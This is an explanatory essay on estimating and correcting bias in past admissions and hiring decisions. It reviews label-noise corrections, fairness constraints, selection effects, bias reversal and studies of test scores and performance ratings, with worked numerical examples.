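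The method fails if the errors depend on the features. A fixed bonus for men would have this effect, because it changes decisions only near the cut-off. Suppose that 75 per cent of the women with high grades and 25 per cent of those with low grades were really qualified. Suppose also that, among the qualified women, the panel rejected 16 per cent of those with high grades and 72 per cent of those with low grades. As before, half of all the women are qualified, the panel rejected 30 per cent of the qualified women, and the recorded rates are 63 and 7 per cent. The correction gets the overall share right but puts the effect of a high grade at 0.80, which is further from the true 0.50 than the uncorrected 0.56.

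The error rates must also be estimated. Wang and colleagues estimate them from the biased labels, by fitting a preliminary model and treating a record as a probable error when the model gives the opposite label a high probability. If the panel accepted 70 per cent of the women with the best files, this method may count the rejections of the other 30 per cent as errors. That is correct if every woman with such a file was qualified, but if only 70 per cent were, the panel may have made no errors.

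Wang and colleagues tested the correction on data whose labels they had corrupted. On a set of income records, a model fitted to the corrupted labels was 76 per cent accurate, and its error rates for men and women differed by up to 8.4 percentage points. Correcting with the true rates of label error raised accuracy to 81 per cent and cut the gap to 1.5 points. With estimated rates, the gap fell about as far but accuracy did not improve. The correction made the model worse when they applied it to the original labels, which had no added errors. Accuracy fell from 84 to 77 per cent, and the gap grew from 0.5 to 3.5 points.

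### The nearest fair labelling

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, do not need error rates. They assume that the true labels satisfy a stated fairness condition, for example that each group contains the same share of qualified people. They also assume that the deciders tried to be accurate, so the biased labels are as close as possible to the true ones while still showing the bias. They measure closeness by KL divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities.

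When the condition concerns a group's overall acceptance rate, the closest biased labelling divides the odds of acceptance by the same factor for every member of the group. To undo the bias, the analyst multiplies the odds by that factor. Suppose the school knows that half of its female applicants were qualified. Multiplying their odds by about 2.8 raises the average from 35 to 50 per cent and changes the recorded rates of 63 and 7 per cent to 83 and 17 per cent.

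| Assumption about the panel's decisions on women | High grades: share qualified | Low grades: share qualified | Effect of a high grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| Errors equally common among all qualified women | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| As close as possible to the true labels | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| Errors mostly affect women with low grades | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Every row fits the same record. In the last three rows, half of the women are qualified and the panel rejected 30 per cent of the qualified women. An analyst who knew both figures exactly could therefore still put the effect of a high grade anywhere from 0.50 to 0.80, depending on which qualified women the panel rejected.

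Multiplying the odds by a constant adds a constant to the log-odds, so Jiang and Nachum in effect assume a fixed penalty like the one described earlier for yes-or-no decisions. Under this assumption, the weight on grades among women in a logistic model stays at 3.1. Assuming that errors are equally common would raise it to 4.4.

Jiang and Nachum fit a model, measure how far its predictions depart from the fairness condition, and give more weight to the disadvantaged group's acceptances and less to its rejections. They then refit the model and repeat the process until the predictions meet the condition. They leave the recorded labels unchanged, which they consider legally safer because a court might regard altered labels as falsified data.

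They tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after changing a random fifth of the training labels to "2". A model fitted to these labels recognised 88.2 per cent of new digits. Reweighting raised this to 96.2 per cent, close to the 97.9 per cent of a model fitted to the true labels. But the researchers set the method to make 2s a tenth of its predictions, which is their true share. An admissions office doesn't know what share of women are qualified. If it assumes that women and men are equally qualified when they are not, as in the public service example, the method will move the labels away from the truth.

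### A fairness constraint

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, show that a constraint on the model can sometimes undo the bias without an estimate of its size. Suppose the best possible rule misjudges one applicant in ten, and the panel rejected half of all qualified women. Among the women this rule would accept, 90 per cent are qualified, but the panel accepted only 45 per cent. A model trained to agree with the record as often as possible will reject every woman, because rejection is the more common label even among those the best rule would accept.

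The recommended constraint, equal opportunity, requires the model to accept the same proportion of men and women among applicants the panel accepted. A model that rejects every woman would therefore have to reject every man too, which is a serious mistake if most applicants are men and their labels are right. The best rule satisfies the constraint because the panel wrongly rejected some qualified women at random, so the women it accepted are a representative sample of all qualified women.

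Blum and Stangl prove that, with unlimited data, the constrained model is exactly the best rule if, for example, the disadvantaged group makes up no more than a third of applicants and the best rule misjudges fewer than a quarter of people. Under these conditions, the result holds whatever proportion of the group's qualified members the panel rejected, as long as it did not reject all of them.

Equalized odds, a stricter constraint, can do worse because it also requires the model to accept equal proportions of the men and women whom the panel rejected. The best rule fails this test on the biased record because it accepts many qualified women whom the panel turned down. Liao and Naghizadeh also find that equal opportunity is robust to this kind of labelling error but equalized odds is not. A different set of constraints is robust to errors in measuring the features, so the analyst has to know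 what kind of bias occurred before choosing a constraint.

Blum and Stangl's proof assumes that the two groups are equally qualified, that the best rule is equally accurate for both, and that the panel wrongly rejected women but never wrongly accepted them. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other distributions and kinds of model, as long as the best rule is fair and robust.

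A fairness constraint can do harm when labels are wrong in both directions. Wang and colleagues flipped 30 per cent of women's labels in the income data, both favourable and unfavourable, and then imposed equal opportunity. Accuracy for men fell from 80 to 73 per cent, although the men's labels were unchanged. The women with favourable labels now included many who did not deserve them, so they were no longer a fair sample of the women who did.

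Even when it succeeds, this method recovers only a yes-or-no rule. If the rule is linear, an analyst can work out how much service makes up for a lower test score, but not how much either adds to true quality.

### A small sample with trusted labels

A school can also pay for better labels on some of its old files. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) uses such a sample to set the error rates in an explicit description of the bias. The description is a short program in ProbLog, a language for rules that hold with a stated probability. One rule might be that the panel rejects a qualified applicant from a poor neighbourhood with probability 0.2. A neural network predicts whether each applicant is truly qualified, and the program converts this into a prediction of the recorded decision. Training adjusts the network until the predicted decisions match the record. The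 analyst then drops the program and uses the network alone.

The bias probabilities can come from outside knowledge or from files with both biased and unbiased labels. Adriaensen and colleagues warn against learning them from the biased labels at the same time as the network, because many combinations of probabilities and network then fit the labels equally well, and some of those networks may be biased. The probabilities do not have to be exact. In artificial data with a true bias probability of 0.3, accuracy was highest when the program used 0.3, and slightly different values reduced it only a little.

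Adriaensen and colleagues' best test used records on 856 students whose exam results were known. In an earlier study, Daphne Lenders and Toon Calders had primed people to be biased against male students and asked them to predict who would pass. The data therefore contain real human misjudgements alongside the correct answers, which is rare. Adriaensen and colleagues' correction, which used the biased predictions and known error rates, predicted the exam results better than the other corrections they tried, though less well than a model trained on the results themselves. When they scored every method against the biased predictions instead, the other corrections looked better.

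A simpler program, which assumed that nobody had wrongly predicted a pass, did even better. Adriaensen and colleagues suggest that this was because only 149 students had failed, too few to estimate that error rate well. A school would need trusted labels for about 320 qualified women to estimate a rejection rate of about 30 per cent to within 5 percentage points, or about 80 to estimate it to within 10.

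For the two committees that gave service a weight of 0.4, the school could ask trusted assessors to rescore some files, then fit a model to the new scores. Suppose the new scores have random errors of about 3 points, and service has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to test results. With 100 files, the standard error of the new weight is 0.3, which is half the difference between 0.4 and 1. With 400 files it is 0.15, which would be enough to tell the committees apart.

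The school still has to decide whose judgments to trust. A second panel from the same department might undervalue public service as much as its colleagues did, even if it read the files without names. Trusting its scores is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, although people can at least see and debate it.

### Agreement among evaluators

One possible assumption is that a judgement is correct when several experienced people reach it independently. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to a child-abuse hotline, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. Existing models predict whether the authorities will later remove the child from home, but that outcome misses at-risk children whom other kinds of help could protect. The paper's method therefore learns from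 the workers' decisions where the workers seem to agree, and from the recorded outcome elsewhere.

Only one worker handled each call, so the researchers have to infer where workers would agree. They fit a model to all the decisions and select the cases where it predicts one decision with near certainty, such as 95 per cent. Then they calculate how each prediction would change if one worker's past decisions counted slightly more. If one or two workers have most of the influence on a prediction, it may reflect their personal habits, so the researchers discard the case. They treat the rest as cases of agreement. They do not use the method to find disagreement, because an uncertain prediction may only mean that the model is poor.

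With this approach, De-Arteaga and colleagues found cases that workers treated as high-risk but that the removal outcome did not capture, and they significantly improved the model's precision on them. They state that the method assumes consistent decisions are correct, and that observed data alone cannot confirm this. For example, if every reader takes 15 points off for a foreign name, their decisions are consistent but wrong. The researchers suggest comparing how often the inferred agreement favours each group. They treat a difference as a warning sign but not as conclusive, because the groups may really differ.

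*Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* (2021) describes the same obstacle in economists' tests for statistical discrimination, which occurs when evaluators judge individuals by what they believe about the group. If evaluators' choices reveal that they differ in their beliefs about a disadvantaged group but not about a favoured one, that suggests statistical discrimination. If their beliefs agree, the test cannot rule it out, because the evaluators may all be discriminating in the same way.

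With stronger assumptions about how evaluators learn, an analyst can infer more from past decisions. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes a model by Aislinn Bohren, Alex Imas and Michael Rosenberg in which each evaluator sees the ratings that earlier evaluators gave. Within that model, an analyst can use observational data to distinguish dislike of a group from accurate beliefs about it and from mistaken ones. The analyst would need successive ratings of the same person, which a school that reads each application once does not have.

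Disagreement between readers can be more useful than agreement. Suppose a school assigns files to readers at random, and one reader's scores imply a weight of 0.4 for public service while another's imply a weight of 1. At least one of them must be wrong. If the school assumes that the true weight falls within the range of the readers' weights, then it is between 0.4 and 1.

### Bounds

An analyst who cannot justify an exact error rate may still be able to justify a limit on it, which would confine the weight to a range. In the earlier example of women with high and low grades, the analyst might assume that the panel accepted no unqualified women and rejected at most 30 per cent of the qualified women at each grade level, in any pattern.

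Among women with high grades, the true share of qualified applicants is then at least 0.63, if the panel made no errors, and at most 0.63/0.7 = 0.90. Among women with low grades, it is between 0.07 and 0.10. The effect of a high grade is smallest if all the errors affected women with low grades, which gives 0.63 − 0.10 = 0.53. It is largest if all the errors affected women with high grades, which gives 0.90 − 0.07 = 0.83. More records would make the estimates of these two bounds more precise but would not narrow the range between them.

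The analyst can also calculate how large the errors would have to be to overturn a conclusion. For a high grade to make no difference, at least 63 per cent of women with low grades would have to be qualified, and the panel would have had to reject at least 89 per cent of those qualified women. Most people would find that hard to believe, so the conclusion that high grades matter is fairly safe, although their exact weight remains uncertain.

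The record can also rule out some assumptions. If errors were equally common among all qualified women, the error rate cannot have been above 37 per cent, because a higher rate would mean that more than 100 per cent of the women with high grades were qualified. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in choice theory. If people's options can depend on their preferences, a population of rational people could produce any pattern of choices, but the data still carry some information about their preferences.

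Limiting the size of the bias also bounds the true weight when the data are scores. In the earlier example, the fitted weight on public service was 0.4. If no application's score was wrong by more than half a point, apart from random error, the bias distorts that weight most when it takes half a point from everyone with above-average service and gives half a point to everyone else. If service follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, this pattern lowers the fitted weight by 0.4, and the reverse pattern raises it by the same amount. The true weight is therefore between 0 and 0.8. A true weight of 1 would require errors of at least 0.75 points on some applications.

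A stronger assumption narrows the range. In the earlier public service example, where the bias depended only on sex, giving men half a point and taking half a point from women changed the weight by just 0.2.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) recommends this kind of analysis when people such as caseworkers have acted on information that the records omit. The limit has to come from outside the decisions. If a school had 200 files scored again without names and no score moved by more than half a point, it could defend a half-point limit on any bias that names cause. It could not use the same limit for how much readers undervalue public service, because that would lower scores equally with or without names.

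## Checking the weights against later performance

An analyst can use later course grades or job performance to test a panel's weights without relying on the panel's judgment. The analyst fits a model that predicts performance from the same features, then compares its weights with those fitted to the decisions. If the panel gave public service a weight of 0.4 and each point of service adds a full point to later performance, the panel undervalued it. But performance data exist only for the people the panel chose, and whoever graded or rated them may share the panel's prejudices.

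### What selection does to a weight

Suppose performance is the sum of two independent traits, A and B, each normally distributed with a variance of 1. A might be a test score, and B the promise that a reader sees in letters and essays. A school judges both perfectly and admits the top 20 per cent of applicants by A + B. The analyst has the admitted students' test scores and later performance, but no record of B.

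Among all applicants, an extra point of A adds one point to performance, so the correct weight is 1. Among admitted students, the fitted weight is about 0.36. To get in, an applicant needed A and B to total at least 1.19. Someone with an A of 0 needed a B of at least 1.19, and admitted students with that A average 1.68 on B. Someone with an A of 2 could get in with a B as low as −0.81, and admitted students with that A average 0.36 on B. The two groups' average performances are 1.68 and 2.36, so two extra points of A appear to add only 0.68.

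Students with weak test scores got in because they were strong in something else. A and B are uncorrelated among applicants but have a correlation of about −0.64 among those admitted, which lowers the weight of A by the same amount. If the analyst could record B and add it to the model, both weights would be 1.

Dawes wrote about this problem in a 1975 *Science* article on graduate admissions criteria and future success. His 1979 paper cites that article for two difficulties that affect any study of accepted students, "restriction of range and a negative covariance structure between predictors". Restriction of range means that admitted students differ less on the test than applicants do. Negative covariance is the trade-off between A and B. The table shows how the effects of the two difficulties differ for several ways of choosing the top 20 per cent.

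| How the school selects | Weight of A among those admitted | Correlation of A with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Admits everyone | 1 | 0.71 |
| On B alone | 1 | 0.91 |
| On ½A + B | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| On A + B | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| On 2A + B | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| On A alone | 1 | 0.42 |

A school that selects on test score A alone admits students with a narrower range of scores, which lowers the correlation between A and later performance but leaves the estimated weight on A correct. The weight becomes wrong when the school trades A off against a factor B that the analyst cannot see. If A and B matter equally but the school selects on 2A + B, it relies on the test twice as much as it should, and the test then appears to have little effect on its students' performance. The test's full effect is visible at a school that ignores it in admissions, so an analyst comparing the two schools might wrongly conclude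 that the test predicts performance only at schools that don't use it.

Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, uses computer simulations to reach a similar conclusion, that correlations among students depend as much on how a school selected them as on what causes success in the wider pool. Small also shows that if success depends on several things, there should be some successful scientists who had low GRE scores, though critics often cite such people as evidence against the test.

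Height in professional basketball is a more familiar case. *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests* (Huber, Cohen and Staub, 2022) reports that among 540 players from the 2018 NBA season, height had no significant correlation with points scored or with an overall measure of a player's contribution, even though heights ranged from 5 feet 9 inches to 7 feet 3 inches. Height still helps in basketball, but a short player reaches the NBA only by being exceptional at other parts of the game.

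Huber and colleagues also ask what would happen if a committee used a useless test. In the two-trait example, suppose performance depends on B alone but the school still selects on A + B. The fitted weight of A is then −0.64, so the useless test looks harmful. In their simulations of ten million applicants, rejecting just 5 per cent gave a useless test a negative correlation with finishing the degree. They conclude that finding no correlation among admitted students is evidence that the test works.

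That conclusion holds only if the committee accepted lower test scores from applicants with other strengths that predict success. If the test was useless and the committee ignored it, the correlation would be zero. Huber and colleagues also warn against pooling degree programmes, because a rich university may attract high scorers and also give its students more help to finish. An analyst therefore needs to know how each committee used the test before interpreting the students' results. A model of the committee's past decisions is good evidence of this.

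### When prejudice makes a group look better

Selection also distorts comparisons between groups, and the distortion can favour the group that suffered discrimination. Suppose men and women are equally good on average, but the school still requires a total of 1.19 on A + B from men and 2.19 from women. The table shows what different models that include sex would predict for applicants with an A of 1.

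| What the model predicts | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | 42% | 12% |
| Performance, fitted to admitted students only | 1.92 | 2.68 |
| Performance, with rejected applicants counted as 0 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| True average performance of all such applicants | 1 | 1 |

A model fitted to the decisions reproduces the prejudice, while one fitted to the admitted students' performance predicts that women will perform 0.76 points better than men with the same test score. This is because a woman with an A of 1 needed a much higher B than a man did to get in. If the school raised the admission threshold for women by another point, this gap would grow to about 1.6.

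Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, call this bias reversal and prove that it follows from three conditions. Outcomes exist only for the people selected. The selector sets a higher bar for one group, whether from dislike or from misjudging its members. And the selector uses information about future performance that the records lack, such as B. Without the third condition, the prejudice would change how many women got in but not how well those admitted with a given test score performed.

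The proof also assumes that performance is measured fairly and that the model includes group membership or features that reveal it. When the features reveal group membership only partly, more prejudice can increase or decrease the gap between the groups. The result still holds if the selector makes random errors in judging applicants, provided the errors are unrelated to the applicants' real quality and their distribution meets a technical condition.

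Rambachan and Roth caution that other kinds of discrimination may have different effects. Suppose the panel reads men's letters carefully but admits women on test scores alone. The women it admits with an A of 1 then have an average B of 0 and an average performance of 1, compared with 1.92 for the men. This time, the panel's unfair treatment of women makes the women it admits look worse than the men.

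Rambachan and Roth tested whether the reversal appears in realistic data, using records of police searches in New York from 2008 to 2013. They treated officers' stated reasons for a stop as the hidden information and cancelled some recorded searches to imitate officers with different amounts of bias against African Americans. As the bias grew, a model predicting who was carrying contraband placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half of the people searched, while a model predicting whom officers would search placed more of them there. Because the researchers built the three conditions into the simulation, it shows that the theorem works with ordinary amounts of data, but not how often real selectors meet those conditions.

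Bias reversal does not repair the injustice. In the example, the model's prediction is less accurate for women than for men, and a school that used it would rank women above equally good men. The same effect can hurt a group that a school has tried to help. If the school lowers its standard for some applicants, those it admits will tend to perform less well than other students with the same recorded features, and a model of performance will give lower scores to later applicants from that group.

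### Readers who differ in leniency

An analyst can learn more about rejected applicants if some readers are more lenient than others. Suppose the school in the two-trait example assigns files to readers at random, and each reader alone decides whom to admit. The readers all rank applicants on A + B, but they admit different proportions.

| Share of files the reader admits | Weight of A among that reader's students |
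|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.74 |
| 95% | 0.89 |
| 100% | 1 |

Random assignment gives each reader a similar pool of applicants, so the rise in the weight comes from selection. An analyst could extend the trend to a reader who admits everyone. But at a selective school, the most lenient reader might admit only 30 per cent, and the estimate would then depend heavily on the curve the analyst chose. The method also fails if lenient readers look for different things from strict ones, or if a committee averages several readers' scores so that no single reader decides.

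The best-known use of this idea comes from bail hearings. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) examines New York City judges, who differ in how many defendants they release before trial. The researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and used a model to choose which of them to detain, until the detention rate matched that of stricter judges. They knew how all of these defendants had behaved after release, so they did not have to guess any outcomes. Their wider simulations suggested that the model could reduce crime by up to a quarter without jailing more people.

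This comparison tests only stricter choices. It could show a school which students admitted by a lenient reader would have been rejected under a better rule, but not which applicants rejected by every reader would have done well. Rambachan's later paper, *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024), uses outcomes observed under more lenient judges to set limits on what the missing outcomes under stricter judges could be. He estimates that at least a fifth of the New York judges made systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' behaviour. Such limits would suit admissions better than a single corrected weight because they show how much the missing outcomes could matter.

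### Admitting people in order to learn

The most direct remedy is to admit some people whom the usual rule would reject. If the school in the example gave 100 places to applicants drawn at random, it could estimate the weight of A with a standard error of 0.1, which is easily precise enough to distinguish 1 from 0.36. But students admitted at random would average 0 on performance, compared with almost 2 for those admitted on merit, and some might fail a course they should never have started. A lottery among applicants close to the cut-off would do far less harm, but the estimated weights would apply only to those applicants.

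*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) proposes a more selective way to experiment. Its algorithm ranks job applicants by how good they might plausibly be, adding a bonus to the predicted score when the prediction is uncertain. For example, a firm might estimate a success rate of 30 per cent for applicants from a familiar background, give or take 2 points, and 25 per cent for those from an unfamiliar one, give or take 10. The upper ends of these ranges are 32 and 35 per cent, so the firm interviews someone from the unfamiliar background. As the firm sees more of these applicants, the uncertainty and the bonus both shrink.

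Researchers tested the algorithm on a large company's records of applicants for professional jobs. The applicants it chose to interview were more likely to be hired than those chosen by the company's own screeners, and more of them were Black or Hispanic. A conventional model also improved the hiring rate but chose far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. This evidence is less direct than a trial's because the researchers had to estimate results for people the company had not interviewed. They also counted applicants as successful if the company hired them after the interview, so the label would still reflect any prejudice among the interviewers.

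### A good predictor that changes little

When a school cannot experiment, it has to use a model to estimate the missing outcomes. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reassessing the Role of Standardized Tests in University Admissions* to find out how useful the GRE is to a public policy master's programme. They had 13,092 applications from nine admissions rounds between 2013 and 2024, but grades for only the 2,159 applicants who enrolled. They measured performance by a student's average grade in the compulsory first-semester economics and statistics courses.

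GRE scores predicted these grades well. Among applicants with the same past grades, each additional four points on the quantitative section was associated with about 0.1 more grade points. A model with past grades and measures of the undergraduate institution's strength explained 18 per cent of the variation in grades, and adding the GRE raised this to 35 per cent. The researchers then ranked all the applicants with each model and selected the top 20 per cent. The estimated grade average was 3.58 for the class chosen without the GRE and 3.63 for the class chosen with it.

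Gaebler and colleagues also gave the models 396 rubric features from the rest of each file. With these features, the model without the GRE explained 24 per cent of the variation, and adding the GRE again raised the figure to 35 per cent. But using the scores improved the class's average by only 0.03 grade points, an even smaller gain than without the rubric features.

They explain the gap between prediction and decision with a formula. If grades and predictions follow bell curves, then

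gain in the class's average = σ × (ρ₁ − ρ₀) × k.

Here σ is the standard deviation of grades, and ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the correlations of the two models' predictions with grades. The factor k increases with selectivity, from 1.4 for a school that admits 20 per cent of applicants to 2.1 for one that admits 5 per cent, so the same improvement in prediction yields a 50 per cent larger gain at the more selective school. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so when that share rises from 24 to 35 per cent, the correlation rises only from 0.49 to 0.59.

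Although the two classes would have similar average grades, using the GRE changes who gets in. With the full file, the models with and without the GRE disagreed about 9.5 per cent of applicants. Half of these got in only with the GRE and half only without it, so about a quarter of the places went to different people. Dividing the 0.03-point gain by that quarter suggests that the students who gained places would average about 0.12 grade points more than the ones they replaced.

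These estimates depend on the imputed grades, which make up about five-sixths of the total. Gaebler and colleagues think there is little room for hidden differences between admitted and rejected applicants, because their data predict who was admitted with an AUC of 0.89. But in the two-trait example, selection on the hidden trait cuts A's weight by almost two-thirds, even though A alone predicts admission with an AUC of about 0.85. The programme considered GRE scores, so the same trade-off could make the scores look less useful than they are.

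Their other checks are more helpful. They got similar results when they looked only at enrolled students, whose grades they did not have to impute, and only at applicants with at least a 10 per cent chance of being admitted and enrolling. A hidden factor would also have to affect the models with and without the GRE quite differently to overturn the comparison. The finding that the GRE adds little to this programme's decisions therefore seems fairly sound, though the figure of 0.03 is less certain.

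Gaebler and colleagues also scored applicants on a broader scale, from 4 to 20, that included leadership and public service. The algorithm's class averaged 15.5 without GRE scores and 15.7 with them, while the applicants officers actually admitted averaged 14.9. They infer that an algorithm without test scores substantially outperforms officers who have them. But the scale came from models of officers' ratings and predicted grades, and the algorithm chose whoever scored highest on it. Any selector who valued something the scale left out would look worse, even if their judgement was good.

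### Different schools, opposite weights

Two studies of American undergraduates differ on whether school grades or test scores matter more. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at a Public University System* (Joyce, Afrouzi Khosroshahi and colleagues, 2026) covers students who entered a large urban system between 2010 and 2019. A one-standard-deviation rise in school grades was four to six times as predictive of graduating within six years as the same rise in SAT scores. In forecasts for 2020 to 2024, models that used only school grades were nearly as accurate as models that also used test scores.

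Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, found the reverse at some of the country's most selective colleges. Test scores had four times the standardised weight of school grades in predicting first-year college grades, after adjusting for race, sex and family background. The scores also did not underpredict how well students from less advantaged backgrounds would perform.

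Both results can be right, because the studies measure different outcomes in different students. Finishing a degree over six years may depend more on the steady work that school grades reward. Many applicants to the most selective colleges have nearly perfect school grades, so a standardised weight on grades will be small there even if grades matter as much as they do elsewhere. These colleges also reject most applicants after weighing grades against tests, essays and much else, which can distort both weights. Joyce and colleagues limit their conclusion to public universities with broad access, where selection should distort the estimates less.

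A college should therefore be wary of using weights from another college's outcome study. The Ivy-Plus figures are a poor guide for a university that admits most applicants, as are the public system's figures for a college that admits one in twenty.

### First-year grades as a check on the rubric

Researchers can also use outcome data to test a method for handling bias. Isley and colleagues repeated their admissions experiment with first-year grades in the core quantitative courses instead of the officers' scores. They consider these grades much less likely to be biased. For students who enrolled in 2024, they raised the men's grades and lowered the women's to create a gap of up to 2 grade points, then fitted models to the altered grades.

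Models based on rubric features picked students with higher real grades than models based on text embeddings did. The share of women among their picks also changed much less as the injected bias grew. These results make it less likely that the rubric succeeded in the main experiment only because it resembled the officers' scoring guide.

The check is narrower than the main experiment because it includes only students who were admitted and chose to enrol. It tests how well the models rank students within one intake, not how well they would choose from all the applicants. The researchers did not measure audit bias, because they had not made male and female versions of these students' files. Grades in such courses also do little to distinguish the strongest students. In the programme that Gaebler and colleagues studied, most students got a B+ or an A− in both first-semester courses.

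### When the measure of performance is biased

So far we have assumed that a school or employer can observe performance accurately. But in many jobs, the only record of performance is a supervisor's rating, which can be biased in the same way as the hiring decision.

The group-advantage identity applies to these ratings too. Ignoring selection, if supervisors in the public service example give men the same 3 extra points as the panel did, the weight on service fitted to their ratings will also be 0.4. An analyst testing the panel's weights against these ratings would find perfect agreement and might take it as proof that the panel was right.

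Biased ratings can also hide biased selection. In the earlier example, admitted women with an A of 1 performed 0.76 points better than admitted men with the same score, because the school had set a higher bar for women. If supervisors took 0.76 points off women's ratings, these men and women would appear to perform equally well. The records would then show no sign of discrimination, even though women had faced it in both admissions and ratings.

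Even an accurate measure of performance may partly reflect the decision it is supposed to test. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who expects certain customers to tip badly, serves them less attentively and gets the small tip he predicted. Admissions officers may likewise feel vindicated when a student they favoured does well, even if much of the credit belongs to the teaching. Dawes adds that people whom others consider outstanding get invited to outstanding institutions, where they have better colleagues to learn from.

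Careers in academic economics show how hard it is to separate these effects. *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education* (Bai, Esche and colleagues, 2022) analysed 6,320 applications to a leading American PhD programme between 2013 and 2019, and followed the earlier applicants to their first academic jobs. A score based on referees' ratings and letters affected admission more than a score based on the GRE. Both scores were correlated with getting a post at a top department, but only the referees' score remained significant once the researchers adjusted for the rank of the PhD programme. That adjustment may understate the GRE's importance, since a high score could help a career partly by getting someone into a better programme.

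Applicants with a first degree from an Ivy League university or one of four similar institutions were twice as likely to get into a top-ten programme, and much more likely to become assistant professors at one. Bai and colleagues say they therefore cannot reject the hypothesis that admissions committees use information efficiently and fairly. But the measure of success, being hired, is a decision by another group of economists. If hiring and admissions committees both overrate famous universities, their weights on a famous degree will match even though both are too high. Bai and colleagues assume that economists share a view of quality, and say they cannot judge from their data whether the process is a good one.

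American courts have faced the same problem with employment tests. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), Black employees of a North Carolina paper mill challenged the tests the company used to fill its better-paid jobs. To defend the tests, the company had compared employees' scores with supervisors' opinions about which of two employees was doing the better job. The Supreme Court rejected the study, partly because nobody could tell what standards the supervisors had applied or whether they had all applied the same ones. It also objected that the study covered mainly experienced white workers, whereas the tests were for new applicants, many of them inexperienced and not white. The second objection resembles the problem of selective labels, because the people with recorded performance were unlike the people who would take the tests.

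In the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, adopted in 1978, four federal agencies warned that supervisors' ratings could be biased and told employers to design the ratings and their instructions carefully. The agencies also asked employers to check every measure of performance for anything that would unfairly change one group's scores, especially where groups differed significantly on it. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact law, which weakened the government's pressure on employers to do such studies. The order could not repeal the statute behind the case law, and that statute also lets employees bring their own claims.
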